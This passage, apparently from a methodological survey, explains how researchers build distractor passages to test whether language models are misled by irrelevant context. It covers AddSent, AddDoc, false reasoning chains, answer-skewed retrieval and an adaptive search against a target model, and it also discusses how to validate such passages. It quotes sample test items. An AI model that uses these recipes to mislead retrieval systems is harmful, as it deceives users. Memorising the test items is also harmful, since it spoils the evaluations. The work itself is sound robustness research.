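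These figures can't be used to rank the three kinds of generated passage, because Wu and colleagues used only the generated passage with the highest Contriever score for each question. Each kind scored highest on 26% to 37% of PopQA questions and 29% to 40% of EntityQuestions, so the 22.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo combines results for linkages, comparisons and anecdotes. Their experiments with several passages can't be used to rank the kinds either, because all three appear in the same prompt. Ranking them would require running each model three times on the same questions, with one kind of passage in each run.

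### Faulty inference or mere mention

Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to "over-reasoning", in which a model draws a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In one example that fits this explanation well, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step about who founded Åkerö Castle. It chose Wrangel and cited his involvement in many Swedish estates and castles, which is the inference the linkage passage suggests. But this is only one example, and the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its answer.

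A simpler explanation is that the model favours Baltimore because the word is in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes this effect, called contextual entrainment. Language models gave a higher probability to any word that had appeared in the prompt, even a random one. When the researchers switched off certain attention heads, the effect shrank and the models' output became closer to what they would have produced without the distracting text.

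Mere mention could explain many of the switches with "unrelated" passages, and it fits Llama2-7B's results better than faulty reasoning does. It doesn't explain the difference between grades well, because the Wikipedia passages for Erving also mention Baltimore. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The account of the game names the city three times, but the comparison and the anecdote each name it only once, less often than the Wikipedia passages do.

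In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues offer an explanation between these two. They found that errors caused by irrelevant context follow a regular pattern, in which a model combines an abstract class with cues from the text. For the Erving question, the model would identify the answer as a city and choose the city that the passage makes prominent. It would need to process the question well enough to identify the type of answer, but it would not need to treat Erving's game as evidence of where he was born.

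One could test these explanations by replacing Erving with an unrelated person in a generated passage and leaving every other word unchanged. Baltimore would still appear as often and in equally fluent prose, but without the connection to Erving. If the model still switched as often, the connection would not be the cause.

### Later models

All four models Wu tested date from 2023 or earlier. Later researchers, such as Amiraz and colleagues, have mostly written their own kinds of distractor rather than reuse linkages, comparisons and anecdotes, so the evidence on newer models comes from tests that only resemble Wu's.

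*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write distracting passages for 100 questions from Natural Questions. DeepSeek-V3 replied "I don't know" to 93% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 94%. This looks like an extreme version of GPT-3.5 Turbo's caution with "unrelated" passages. The two models may be good at spotting irrelevant text, or the passages may not have been very tempting.

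*DERELAB* (2026) includes a measure closer to the misrepresentation ratio. The benchmark gives models updates to a problem, some of them irrelevant, and measures how often an irrelevant update leads to a wrong change of answer. On the easier problems, this happened 36.2% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.9% for GPT-5.1 and 0.2% for Qwen3-32B. The measure includes any wrong change, whereas Wu's ratio counts only changes to the wrong target. Even so, the low figures for the stronger models suggest that Wu's percentages don't reliably indicate how current systems behave.

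The models' confidence was less stable than their answers. GPT-5.1's confidence moved only 1.29 times as much after relevant updates as after irrelevant ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's moved more after the irrelevant ones. A distractor may therefore affect a strong model without changing its answer, and the misrepresentation ratio would not show this. Wu and colleagues have released their materials, so a tester could record new memory answers for each current model and then run the Baltimore passages on it.

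## Other ways to produce distractors and how strongly each misleads

Wu and colleagues' method needs a triple for every question, and most questions don't have one. Other methods start from the wording of the question, the gold passage or a search system's results, and some try one addition after another until a particular model fails. Their scores can't be ranked because the questions, models and measures differ. The best comparison comes from Amiraz and colleagues, who ran eight methods on the same questions.

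### Editing the question

AddSent is older than today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied it to SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions that each concern one Wikipedia paragraph. AddSent adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that shares most of its words with the question but is about something else. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" the steps are:

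1. Alter the question. A program swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer. The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up a fixed fake answer for that type, here "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 hand-written grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
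4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

Without the first step, the program would not change "ABC" and "domestic", and the sentence would be a counterfactual passage that gives a false answer to the question itself. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences by hand and found one where the change was too small, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

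They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "New York City" and the model outputs "New York", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 100. AddSent cut the average F1 of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were copied from the added sentence.

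Part of the drop comes from selection. AddSent tries every approved version of the sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score most. With a version picked at random, the 16 models averaged an F1 of 46.6, so selection accounts for about 10 of the 39 points lost. It accounts for a larger share of the drop in people. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when Jia and Liang counted the worst result over several versions, but only to 89.2 with a random version. People make occasional mistakes on any text, and counting only the worst result makes those mistakes weigh more heavily in the score.

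Another weakness is that a model may learn to recognize distractors that always use the same fake answers and position. Jia and Liang retrained one model, BiDAF, on sentences made this way, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the list of fake answers and moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers it had seen in training. A published set of distractors carries a similar risk today, since later models may have trained on it.

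### Changing one detail of real evidence

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) edited the gold passage instead of the question. They used HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight distractors that a program chose for their similar wording. They found that in 26 of 50 sampled questions, a reader could find the answer by matching words, without using one of the two facts.

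One such question asks where the Indian singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. One paragraph names the employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and another gives that company's headquarters as Mumbai. None of the eight distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can look for that word and ignore Warrier. Jiang and Bansal's method, AddDoc, removes this shortcut by copying the paragraph about the company, changing Mumbai to Delhi, and replacing the company's name with the title of a random article. The result describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with headquarters in Delhi. With four such paragraphs in the prompt, their baseline model's answers exactly matched the correct one 26.7% of the time, down from 42.3%. In a sample of 50 examples, they found no new paragraphs that contradicted the correct answer.

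AddDoc no longer lowered F1 when Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three open language models on 2,000 of its examples. Llama 2 improved slightly, from 50.3 to 51.7 with 13 billion parameters and from 53.9 to 54.6 with 70 billion, and Mixtral stayed at 58.0. A likely reason is that the copied paragraph shares no name with the evidence about Warrier, so a model that follows the names from him never arrives at Valencia Street Circuit.

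Copying has the advantage that the distractor matches the evidence in style. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* that if the background text looks unlike the evidence, a model can pick out the evidence by its surface features without understanding how it bears on the question. When their benchmark asks where a football was, for example, the distractors should also be about people carrying things between rooms.

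Wang and colleagues also change one detail, but they look for a true statement that fits the change. They describe each question by its entity, time and place, and alter exactly one of these. Many of their questions come from records of minimum wages in 43 US states and the District of Columbia from 1990 to 2024. A program can move a question about California to another year, or to another state in the same year, and use the real wage recorded there as the wrong target. For other questions, they use different people or things that share a name. They reject any passage whose stated period includes the date in the question, because that passage would apply to the question.

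The resulting passages are true, so a model can't reject them as fabricated, and a search system could easily return them. The method works best for facts that vary by year or place. For a birthplace, the only detail that can be changed is the person.

The easiest way to produce a distractor is to borrow a passage from another question about the same relation, which requires neither a program nor a writer. When Petroni and colleagues tested BERT this way, it lost only half a point if special tokens separated the question from the passage, but 12.4 points if the two texts were run together.

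### Building a false chain of reasoning

Since AddDoc's paragraphs fail because nothing leads to them, Bhuiya and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that form a complete but wrong path to an answer. One of their examples asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team from Maine, played their home games. The method has five steps:

1. Split the question in two. Which arena hosted the home games? (The Androscoggin Bank Colisée.) How many people can it seat? (3,677.) Bhuiya and colleagues took these smaller questions from an earlier dataset, in which people had written or checked them.
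2. Choose a detail to change. A program analyses the grammar, leaves alone the thing that the question asks for ("arena"), and picks a word that describes something else, here "home".
3. Replace the detail. RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, suggests words that fit the sentence, and the program keeps one that is plausible but different enough in meaning. "Home" becomes "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type.
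4. Blank out "Androscoggin Bank Colisée" in the question about seating.
5. Have GPT-4 invent answers to both altered questions and write a passage for each. In one passage, the Maineiacs play their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. In the other, the Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators.

The false path runs from the Maineiacs to the Maple Leaf Arena to 4,500, just as the true one runs from the Maineiacs to the Colisée to 3,677. To choose correctly, a model has to distinguish "home" from "playoff". GPT-4 wrote the passages from a prompt that required invented names, 75 to 100 words per passage, an encyclopedic tone, and no contradiction of the real evidence. The new passages replaced some of HotpotQA's own distractors, so the tested models' prompts still held ten paragraphs.

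The hockey example is somewhat ambiguous because some playoff games are also home games, so a careful reader might wonder whether the team had two home arenas. In another of their examples, which avoids this problem, the question is who made the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The false passages describe a 1983 game by Atari and name the creator of its remake. The developer's name rules out the Atari game, but GPT-4 followed the false passages anyway.

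These are the F1 scores with HotpotQA's original paragraphs and with the false chains:

| Model | Original paragraphs | With false chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4, two false passages | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false passages | 91.1 | 77.0 |

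GPT-4's results come from only 250 questions, but they show that passages a model wrote itself can mislead it. Scores fell further with more passages. GPT-3.5 lost 20.6 F1 points with two passages and 35.4 with four. F1 doesn't show whether a model that missed the seating question answered 4,500 or something else, so these drops can't be compared with a misrepresentation ratio.

Bhuiya and colleagues believe the passages are so misleading because they form a complete chain. To test this, they mixed passages from different chains, so that no false chain was complete. The smaller Llama 2 then lost 7.0 points, compared with 15.2 for connected passages, and the other two open models also did better. But GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with the unconnected passages (25.2 points against 23.8), so passages that each closely resembled part of the question were enough to mislead it.

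In their quality check, they read all 132 sets of passages in which an ordinary word such as "home" had changed, and discarded 13 because a passage contradicted the evidence. They also read a random 100 of the 547 sets with a changed name and found no contradictions. Changing an ordinary word may be riskier because the replacement can overlap with it in meaning, as "playoff" does with "home". However, finding no contradictions in 100 sets is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 16 faulty sets among the 547.

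Bhuiya and colleagues also asked five people to answer 49 of the questions using the key sentences of the real and false passages. Participants got 70.6% right on average, and a score that rewards agreement among them was 84.6%. The paper concludes that the passages give people no difficulty. That seems too strong, because nobody answered the same questions without the false passages, so there is no way to tell which errors those passages caused and which were ordinary slips.

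### Four ways to mention a wrong answer

Amiraz and colleagues varied how a passage presents its misleading content. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a question and its correct answer, along with two worked examples of the type of passage they wanted. One example asks which city the Petronas Towers are in, and the correct answer is Kuala Lumpur.

| Type | What the passage does | Worked example |
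| --- | --- | --- |
| Related topic | Moves from the question to a neighbouring subject | A travel agency that sells tickets for the towers has its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | Describes an imagined or past situation in which the answer would differ | Planners considered building the towers in Petaling Jaya, another Malaysian city |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and denies it | Petaling Jaya has many attractions, although the towers are not there |
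| Modal | Gives a wrong answer as a guess | A singer in a quiz thinks that the towers are in Petaling Jaya, but isn't sure |

The modal passage only loosely fits the definition of a distractor, because a hesitant claim is still some evidence. A person who knew nothing else would do better to guess Petaling Jaya than a random city. For the same reason, "Julius Erving may have been born in Baltimore" falls somewhere between the account of his game there and a counterfactual passage. The negated passage is also evidence, but against the wrong answer it mentions.

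In practice the types overlap. Claude wrote one passage as a modal distractor about the film in which Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" appeared. The passage reports a popular belief that the film was *Smokey and the Bandit II* and adds that the belief is incorrect, which makes it a denial. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though it was also given the gold passage.

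### The distracting effect

To compare passages, Amiraz and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on a planted wrong answer. They put one passage and the question in a prompt, told the model to answer only from the passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

Amiraz and colleagues fill in the refusal "NO-RESPONSE" as the answer and read the probability the model assigns to its first token. The distracting effect is one minus this probability, so a probability of 0.97 gives an effect of 0.03. Because the model doesn't have to generate any text, the measure takes little enough compute to use on thousands of passages.

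The tester also needs no record of the model's memory answers, but the distracting effect doesn't reflect what the model would have answered. If a model reads about Erving's game in Baltimore, ignores the instruction and is about to write "New York City" from memory, the passage gets a high score without having misled the model. A refusal worded differently, such as "The passage does not say", would also be scored as an answer, because only the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" counts as a refusal.

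Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure to rank passages for the same question. A model's tendency to answer from memory should raise all of those scores about equally. Comparing scores between models is less reliable. Falcon-3-3B often did not follow the instruction to refuse, so nearly every passage appeared highly distracting for it.

### Distractors from a search system

Four of the eight methods take distractors from search results. The simplest uses the highest-ranked Wikipedia passage that doesn't contain or imply the correct answer, and a variant reranks the results before choosing.

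The other two use what Amiraz and colleagues call answer-skewed retrieval. Ordinary search tends to favour passages that contain the answer, which are useless as distractors. Their version subtracts the vector of the correct answer, a, from that of the question:

q′ = q − λa

With the dot-product score described earlier, a passage d then receives

q′ · d = q · d − λ(a · d)

A passage's score rises with its similarity to the question and falls with its similarity to the answer. For the Erving question, accounts of his life would score higher and descriptions of New York City would score lower. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as before. At 2, it returned passages so far off topic that their average distracting effect was only 0.08. Amiraz and colleagues chose 1.

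For a question about when a car first had an airbag, this search followed by reranking found a passage about the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo, the first car with standard airbags for both driver and passenger. The correct answer is the 1970s. When given both this passage and the gold passage, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987.

*MUDDLE* (2026) applies the same idea to longer texts. It surrounds the one relevant document with whole documents that look like it, including their images, and tests random documents as a separate condition.

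### Which methods misled most

Amiraz and colleagues compared the eight methods on 4,700 questions and seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each method supplied one passage per question. Ordinary search, with or without the reranker, was among the most distracting methods on every set of questions. Among the generated types, modal passages misled the models most and related-topic passages misled them least. Answer-skewed search without a reranker also produced weak distractors.

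Related-topic passages ranked low, whereas the "related" grade was the most misleading in Wu's results. The instructions may explain the difference. Wu's generator had to tie Erving closely to a chosen city, while the related-topic prompt told Claude to move on to another subject. A model is unlikely to mistake the travel agency's offices in Rome for the answer to a question about the towers. A distractor probably needs a plausible wrong answer as well as a shared topic.

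Reranked search produced the most misleading passage more often than any other method, but another method did better on about 48% of questions. Hypothetical, negated and modal passages each accounted for a noticeable share of those questions. A tester who wants hard distractors for every question should therefore generate several kinds and keep the most misleading, although the resulting set will be selected for difficulty.

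Some of the most distracting search results may mislead because they reasonably support a wrong answer. The anime series *One Piece* first aired on the American channel Cartoon Network in April 2005, but the top distractor for a question about that date reports that episodes dubbed by a particular company aired there on 29 September 2007. Its distracting effect was 1.0 for all seven models. A person with only this passage might well answer 2007 too. Amiraz and colleagues removed passages that contained or implied the correct answer, but this filter doesn't catch passages that support a wrong one.

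They then put distractors beside the gold passage, using questions from Natural Questions. They called a distractor hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2, and averaged over both orders of the passages. These are the shares of correct answers in per cent for four of the models:

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
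| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points. This supports the measure, because passages that misled a model when shown alone also did more harm beside the gold passage. The effect is also much larger than Wang and colleagues found with true passages about the wrong year or place, which changed only 0.9% of answers to the wrong target when shown beside the gold passage. Three differences could explain the gap: Wang's passages state their year or place explicitly, the models already answered the questions correctly from memory, and the passages weren't chosen for their effect on a model. The 6 to 11 point drop applies to unusually misleading passages and isn't an estimate of the harm from a typical search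 result.

The models also tended to be misled by the same passages. Amiraz and colleagues found high rank correlations between the models' scores, and argue that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage. Part of the agreement may come from the questions instead, because every model could answer a question about a famous fact from memory, whatever the passage contains. The models also disagreed sharply on some passages, such as one about airbag patents from the early 1950s that scored 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

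Still, the correlations suggest that testers can save money by screening thousands of passages with a small open model, since many of the passages it finds hard will probably be hard for similar models too. We don't know whether this extends to the strongest current systems, because all seven models date from 2024.

### Searching for additions that make a model fail

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus* (later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*), go further and use the tested model's own errors to guide the writing. They add sentences to multiple-choice questions until the model fails. The additions form a tree, with the original question at the root and a longer version of the question at each branch:

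1. Ask the model the original question five times and record the share of correct answers, r.
2. For each wrong option, have a second model write one sentence that makes the option seem plausible without endorsing it. A question with three wrong options gets three new versions.
3. Discard any version that changes the meaning of the question or is more than ten times as long as the original.
4. Ask the model each remaining version five times. If all five answers are wrong, the version goes on the list of successes.
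5. Give every other version a priority, take the one with the highest priority, and return to step 2 to add another sentence to it.

The priority depends on r and on the depth of the version in the tree:

priority = exp(2 / r) / depth

If the model is right once in five attempts, exp(2 / r) is about 22,000. The value falls to about 150 if the model is right twice and about 7 if it is always right. The search therefore nearly always continues from the version closest to defeating the model. It abandons a branch when the model still answers correctly all five times on every new version. It also closes a branch that has produced more than three successes, keeping three of them.

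Huang and colleagues ran this search with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as both the writer and the target. They then tested seven models on the results and on versions made in simpler ways:

| Version of the questions | Average accuracy of seven models |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 84.3% |
| Made longer without changing the meaning | 75.7% |
| Distractions written from a single prompt | 77.4% |
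| Distractions found by the search | 32.3% |

A single round of prompted distractions did no more harm than making the questions longer. Almost all of the effect comes from the search, so how to interpret it depends on how the search selects examples.

### Why selecting on failure inflates the weakness

The search returns only the questions on which it succeeded, which was 59% of them in one run without filtering. GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5% on the returned questions. If it still answered all the others correctly, its accuracy over the full set would be about 52%, which is still a large drop from 89% but far above 18.5%. Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to discard questions that would be hard to disrupt, which raised the success rate to 82%. This saves money but leaves an even less typical set of questions.

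A search that tries many versions will also find some that the model fails five times in a row by chance. Every version on the list had met that condition, yet GPT-4o-mini got 18.5% of them right in the later test. The tester therefore needs a fresh set of answers and should report only those.

The algorithm also lists a question if the model fails the original version, without a distractor, five times. Such failures show a lack of knowledge. As described earlier, recording the model's answers without distractors and dropping the questions it misses would exclude them.

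Selection may also explain why GPT-4o-mini scored lower on the questions from its own search (18.5%) than on those from a search by the stronger GPT-4o (23.5%). Huang and colleagues instead conclude that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses. But in each search the same model wrote the additions and was tested on them, so GPT-4o-mini's list contains the questions it had already failed. It would do worse on that list even if it had no insight into its weaknesses.

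The results for models that took no part in the search are better evidence. On GPT-4o-mini's list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 39.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 87.9% to 49.5%. The search couldn't have selected for chance errors by these two models, but it could still have favoured questions that are hard for every model. The right baseline is therefore the two models' accuracy on the same questions without the added text.

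A search for failures also tends to find faulty additions. If an added sentence makes the wrong option reasonable, the model will choose that option and the search will count this as a success. One question asks how drinking coffee affects growth, and the correct option is that it doesn't. The added text reports that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and affect growth. This is evidence for the wrong option, so it isn't a distractor by the definition used here. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, cited it when choosing that option.

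Human reviewers checked 800 of the questions and judged that the correct answer was unchanged in 91.0% to 99.0% of them, depending on the dataset. The coffee example could pass that check, because the new text could mislead the model without changing the truth about coffee.

Such a search can reveal a weakness in a model and give developers examples to study, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness appears in ordinary use.

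### Choosing a recipe

The choice of method depends mainly on what the tester already has and on whether the result should describe typical use or the worst case. For reasoning problems with no evidence to edit, a tester can also produce distractors with a prompt alone, as *Lost in the Noise* does.

| Recipe | What it requires | When it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited question: AddSent, by Jia and Liang | A paragraph with the answer, and people to correct the sentences | Checking whether a model merely matches words | Models can learn the fixed fake answers |
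| Copied gold passage: AddDoc, by Jiang and Bansal | A two-step question with its evidence | A cheap minimum test | Did not lower the scores of three language models |
| True fact about another year, place or namesake, by Wang and colleagues | Records of the same fact for several cases | Questions whose answers change | Few suitable facts for some relations |
| False chain, by Bhuiya and colleagues | A question that splits into two steps | Combining facts from several documents | A changed word may still fit the question |
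| Hypothetical, negated and modal passages, by Amiraz and colleagues | A question, its answer and a capable generator | Small collections, and tests of how a model treats uncertain claims | Modal passages partly support the wrong answer |
| Top search results without the answer, also tested by Amiraz and colleagues | A search system and its documents | Estimating how a deployed system will behave | Some results support a wrong answer |
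| Search against a model, by Huang and colleagues | Many queries to the tested model | Finding failures to study or repair | Overstates how often the model fails |

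## Checking that a distractor leaves the right answer unchanged

Each of these recipes can produce a passage that isn't a distractor. If the passage contains the correct answer, it helps the model. If it changes the correct answer, makes the question ambiguous or reasonably supports the wrong target answer, the model may be right to change its answer, but the test will still count the change as a failure.

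One of Wu and colleagues' printed examples has this problem. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo who was the screenwriter for *The Man*, it named Jim Piddock from memory and described a comedy released in 2005. The generated distractors describe *The Man* as a political drama of the 1960s and compare it with Gore Vidal's *The Best Man*. They concern a different film, presumably the 1972 one that Rod Serling wrote. Vidal is still the wrong answer, but a model that uses the passages to identify the film could reasonably drop Piddock too.

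Wu and colleagues checked their memory answers for entailment and consistency. For the distractors, they describe only an instruction telling GPT-4 Turbo not to say or hint where Erving was born. Testers can do more, starting with a simple text search.

### Searching for the answer as text

The simplest check is a program that rejects any passage containing the correct answer. For the Erving question, a search for "New York City" would miss "Manhattan", "the Big Apple" and "East Meadow", his real birthplace. The search list should include every answer the dataset accepts, common alternative names and the answer the model gives from memory.

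A text search also rejects harmless passages. Amiraz and colleagues drop every passage that contains the correct answer, even if the passage doesn't connect it with the question. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, put such passages in a separate "neutral" class. Adding as many as three neutral passages to the five already in the prompt changed their question-answering system's accuracy by at most 1.8 points, so a tester with passages to spare probably loses little by rejecting them.

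Searching a distractor for the wording of the correct answer is useless when the passage can give that answer in other words. As an example of a negated passage, Amiraz and colleagues use a sentence saying it is a common misconception that students don't pay tax on their earnings. If the question is whether students pay tax, that sentence gives the correct answer without containing the word "yes".

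### Testing what the passage implies

An entailment check can catch the tax example. Amiraz and colleagues give a trained classifier the passage and the statement "the answer to {question} is {answer}", with both blanks filled in. They reject the passage if the statement follows from it.

They ran this check only for the correct answer, so passages that support a wrong one, such as the *One Piece* passage, could pass. Running it again with the targeted wrong answer would fix this. For the Erving question, the classifier would test the statement once with New York City and once with Baltimore, and a proper distractor would imply neither version.

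Even then, a passage saying that Erving was born in Chicago would pass. Many entailment classifiers can help here because they also detect contradictions. Won and colleagues generate several types of passage. The type closest to a distractor, which they call adversarial, must neither contain the correct answer nor contradict a sentence that states it. The Chicago passage would fail this test because it contradicts "born in New York City". The method works less well when several answers can be true together, as when a film has two screenwriters.

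The classifier also makes mistakes. Xie and colleagues' classifier was nearly always right, but on background texts that a model had written to support its own answer. Distractors are harder to classify because they are deliberately written to come close to stating an answer. It would be better to measure the classifier's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of distractors. Subject matter is also relevant, and Won and colleagues used separate classifiers for medical questions, astronomy questions and everything else.

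### Using a language model as a filter

A language model can judge things that an entailment classifier isn't built for, such as whether an added sentence changes what the question means. Huang and colleagues had a model compare each lengthened question with the original, and discarded the versions it judged to have changed in meaning. Human reviewers then read 800 of the questions that had passed and found that 6% to 13%, depending on the dataset, no longer meant the same as the original. A low removal rate, such as the 2.7% in *Lost in the Noise*, is therefore hard to interpret, because the passages may be good or the filter may miss bad ones.

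A weak filter can also throw out good distractors, especially the most misleading ones. Wang and colleagues' models failed to recognise more than a third of the distractors as inapplicable. If those models had been used as filters, they would have removed these valid passages and made the test too easy. The filter should be a stronger model than the ones under test, ideally from a different developer.

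Judging one passage at a time also helps. Won and colleagues showed GPT-4o the gold passage with one other passage and asked how the two were related. It was right almost every time, but its accuracy dropped considerably when they showed it all five passages at once.

Checking each passage separately can miss an answer that is supported only by a combination of passages. Suppose one passage says that Erving and Bonaparte were born in the same city, and another says that Bonaparte was born in Baltimore. Together they imply that Erving was born in Baltimore, though neither passage does alone. Passages that will appear in the same prompt should therefore also be checked together.

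### Review by people

People can catch faults that no one thought to program a check for, but their time is limited. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, kept the work manageable by using templates. For each of 100 school arithmetic problems, they wrote four sentence templates on the same topic and chose four more from a short general list, which includes "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]." Filling the blanks with different names and numbers produced 58,052 problems. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged, which took much less work because most of the text came from little more than 400 templates.

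The questions reviewers answer matter as much as the number of items they see. Huang and colleagues asked five computer science students whether each longer question meant the same as the original and whether the correct answer was still the same. They didn't ask whether the added text gave a model a fair reason to choose a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the question asks where it never stops raining, and the added text mentions tropical regions with frequent rain throughout the year. Frequent rain isn't constant rain, so a model that picks a rainy place has made a mistake. The coffee example described earlier, however, cites research that supports the wrong option, which gives a model a fair reason to choose it. Both items could pass the review because the correct answer is unchanged in each.

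A third question would separate them: "If you knew nothing else about this subject, what would you answer after reading this passage?" Reviewers should answer that they can't tell. They shouldn't know which answer the tester planted, and replacing Erving's name with an invented one would stop them from relying on memory. If many of them then choose Baltimore, the passage is evidence for Baltimore, regardless of the classifier's output.

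When reviewers check only a sample of passages, they should sample separately from each method of making them. Bhuiya and colleagues discarded about a tenth of the sets in which they had changed an ordinary word, but found no contradictions in their sample of sets with a changed name.

### When the added text makes the question ambiguous

A distractor can make a pronoun in the question ambiguous, and this fault is easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues give a good example. In the original problem, a gardener called Kim starts with 80 cherry pits, a quarter of them grow into saplings, and Kim sells six. The question is how many saplings "she" still has, and the answer is 14. The added sentence is "Kim's mother plants 20 more potatoes." Now "she" could be Kim or her mother, and we aren't told how many cherry saplings her mother has.

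This fault lies in how the new sentence affects the question. A text search wouldn't find it, because the sentence doesn't contain the answer, and an entailment check probably wouldn't either, because a sentence about potatoes implies nothing about cherry saplings. Shi and colleagues repaired it by changing the question to "How many cherry saplings does Kim have left?" A tester who makes such a repair should also use the new wording in the prompt without the distractor, so that the two prompts differ only in the added sentence.

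PopQA's questions name their subjects, so pronouns rarely cause problems, but shared names do. More than one film is called *The Man*, for example, and a distractor passage about one of them may change which film the question seems to be about. Adding a year or a profession to the question removes most of this ambiguity.

Shi and colleagues also made sure that their added sentences didn't alter quantities that people might share. For example, families often pool their money, so a sentence about a mother's spending could change how much her daughter has.

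### Whether a hint counts as evidence

Some distractors pass all these checks and still seem to suggest an answer. People disagree about whether a model may act on that suggestion, and this disagreement affects how we should read the results in Wu's study.

People usually mention things because they are relevant. If someone asks where Julius Erving was born and a friend replies that Baltimore remembers him fondly, the listener will probably take this as a hint that he was born there. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference implicature. Wu's prompt arguably invites the same inference, because it presents the passage under the heading "Information" and tells the model to answer according to that information and its own knowledge. On this view, a model that chooses Baltimore is reading the passage as people normally would.

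School problems create the same expectation, since nearly every number in them is there for a reason. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. With each of three prompting methods, Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave Lucy's balance as $66 instead of $76, apparently because it subtracted the rent as if Lucy paid it. A pupil might read the problem the same way, since it gives no other reason for mentioning the rent.

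A careful reader can still see that the passage states no birthplace, just as the problem doesn't say that Lucy pays her mother's rent. GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes identify such gaps too. When Wu and colleagues asked it whether Gore Vidal wrote *The Man*, it replied that the passages didn't say so, though it had chosen Vidal from a list of options when given the same passages.

Grice's rules of conversation can also support the opposite inference, that Erving came from somewhere else. A writer who knew that Erving was born in Baltimore would surely mention it when describing his connection with the city. The passage instead says that he played a memorable game there and calls the venue "their court", which is how people describe a visitor. The anecdote about the charity event gives Bonaparte's birthplace but not Erving's.

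Even if the passage counts as evidence, it is weak. The usual rule for updating a belief is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(passage | born in Baltimore) / P(passage | born elsewhere)

Suppose a reader gives Baltimore a 1% chance beforehand, and such a passage is three times as likely to exist if Erving was born there as if he wasn't. The passage then raises the chance to about 3%. That might justify a small change in confidence, but a model that would otherwise answer East Meadow shouldn't change its answer. The ratio also depends on where the passage came from, because a friend chooses a reply to be helpful, while a search system returns whatever text resembles the question.

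The options available to the model matter most when it doesn't know the answer. If it can say "I'm not sure", it should, and choosing Baltimore is a mistake. But if it must choose between Baltimore and its own guess, even weak evidence can be a reasonable basis for choosing. Wu and colleagues offered the "not sure" option, so this objection weakens their results less than it would weaken results from a forced choice.

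Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that implicature is only part of the explanation. They told Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, which should cancel the assumption that everything in the problem matters. This instruction raised its accuracy with step-by-step prompting from 72.4% to 77.8%. Codex had scored 95% on the original problems, so the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

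### Passages that deny or hedge a wrong answer

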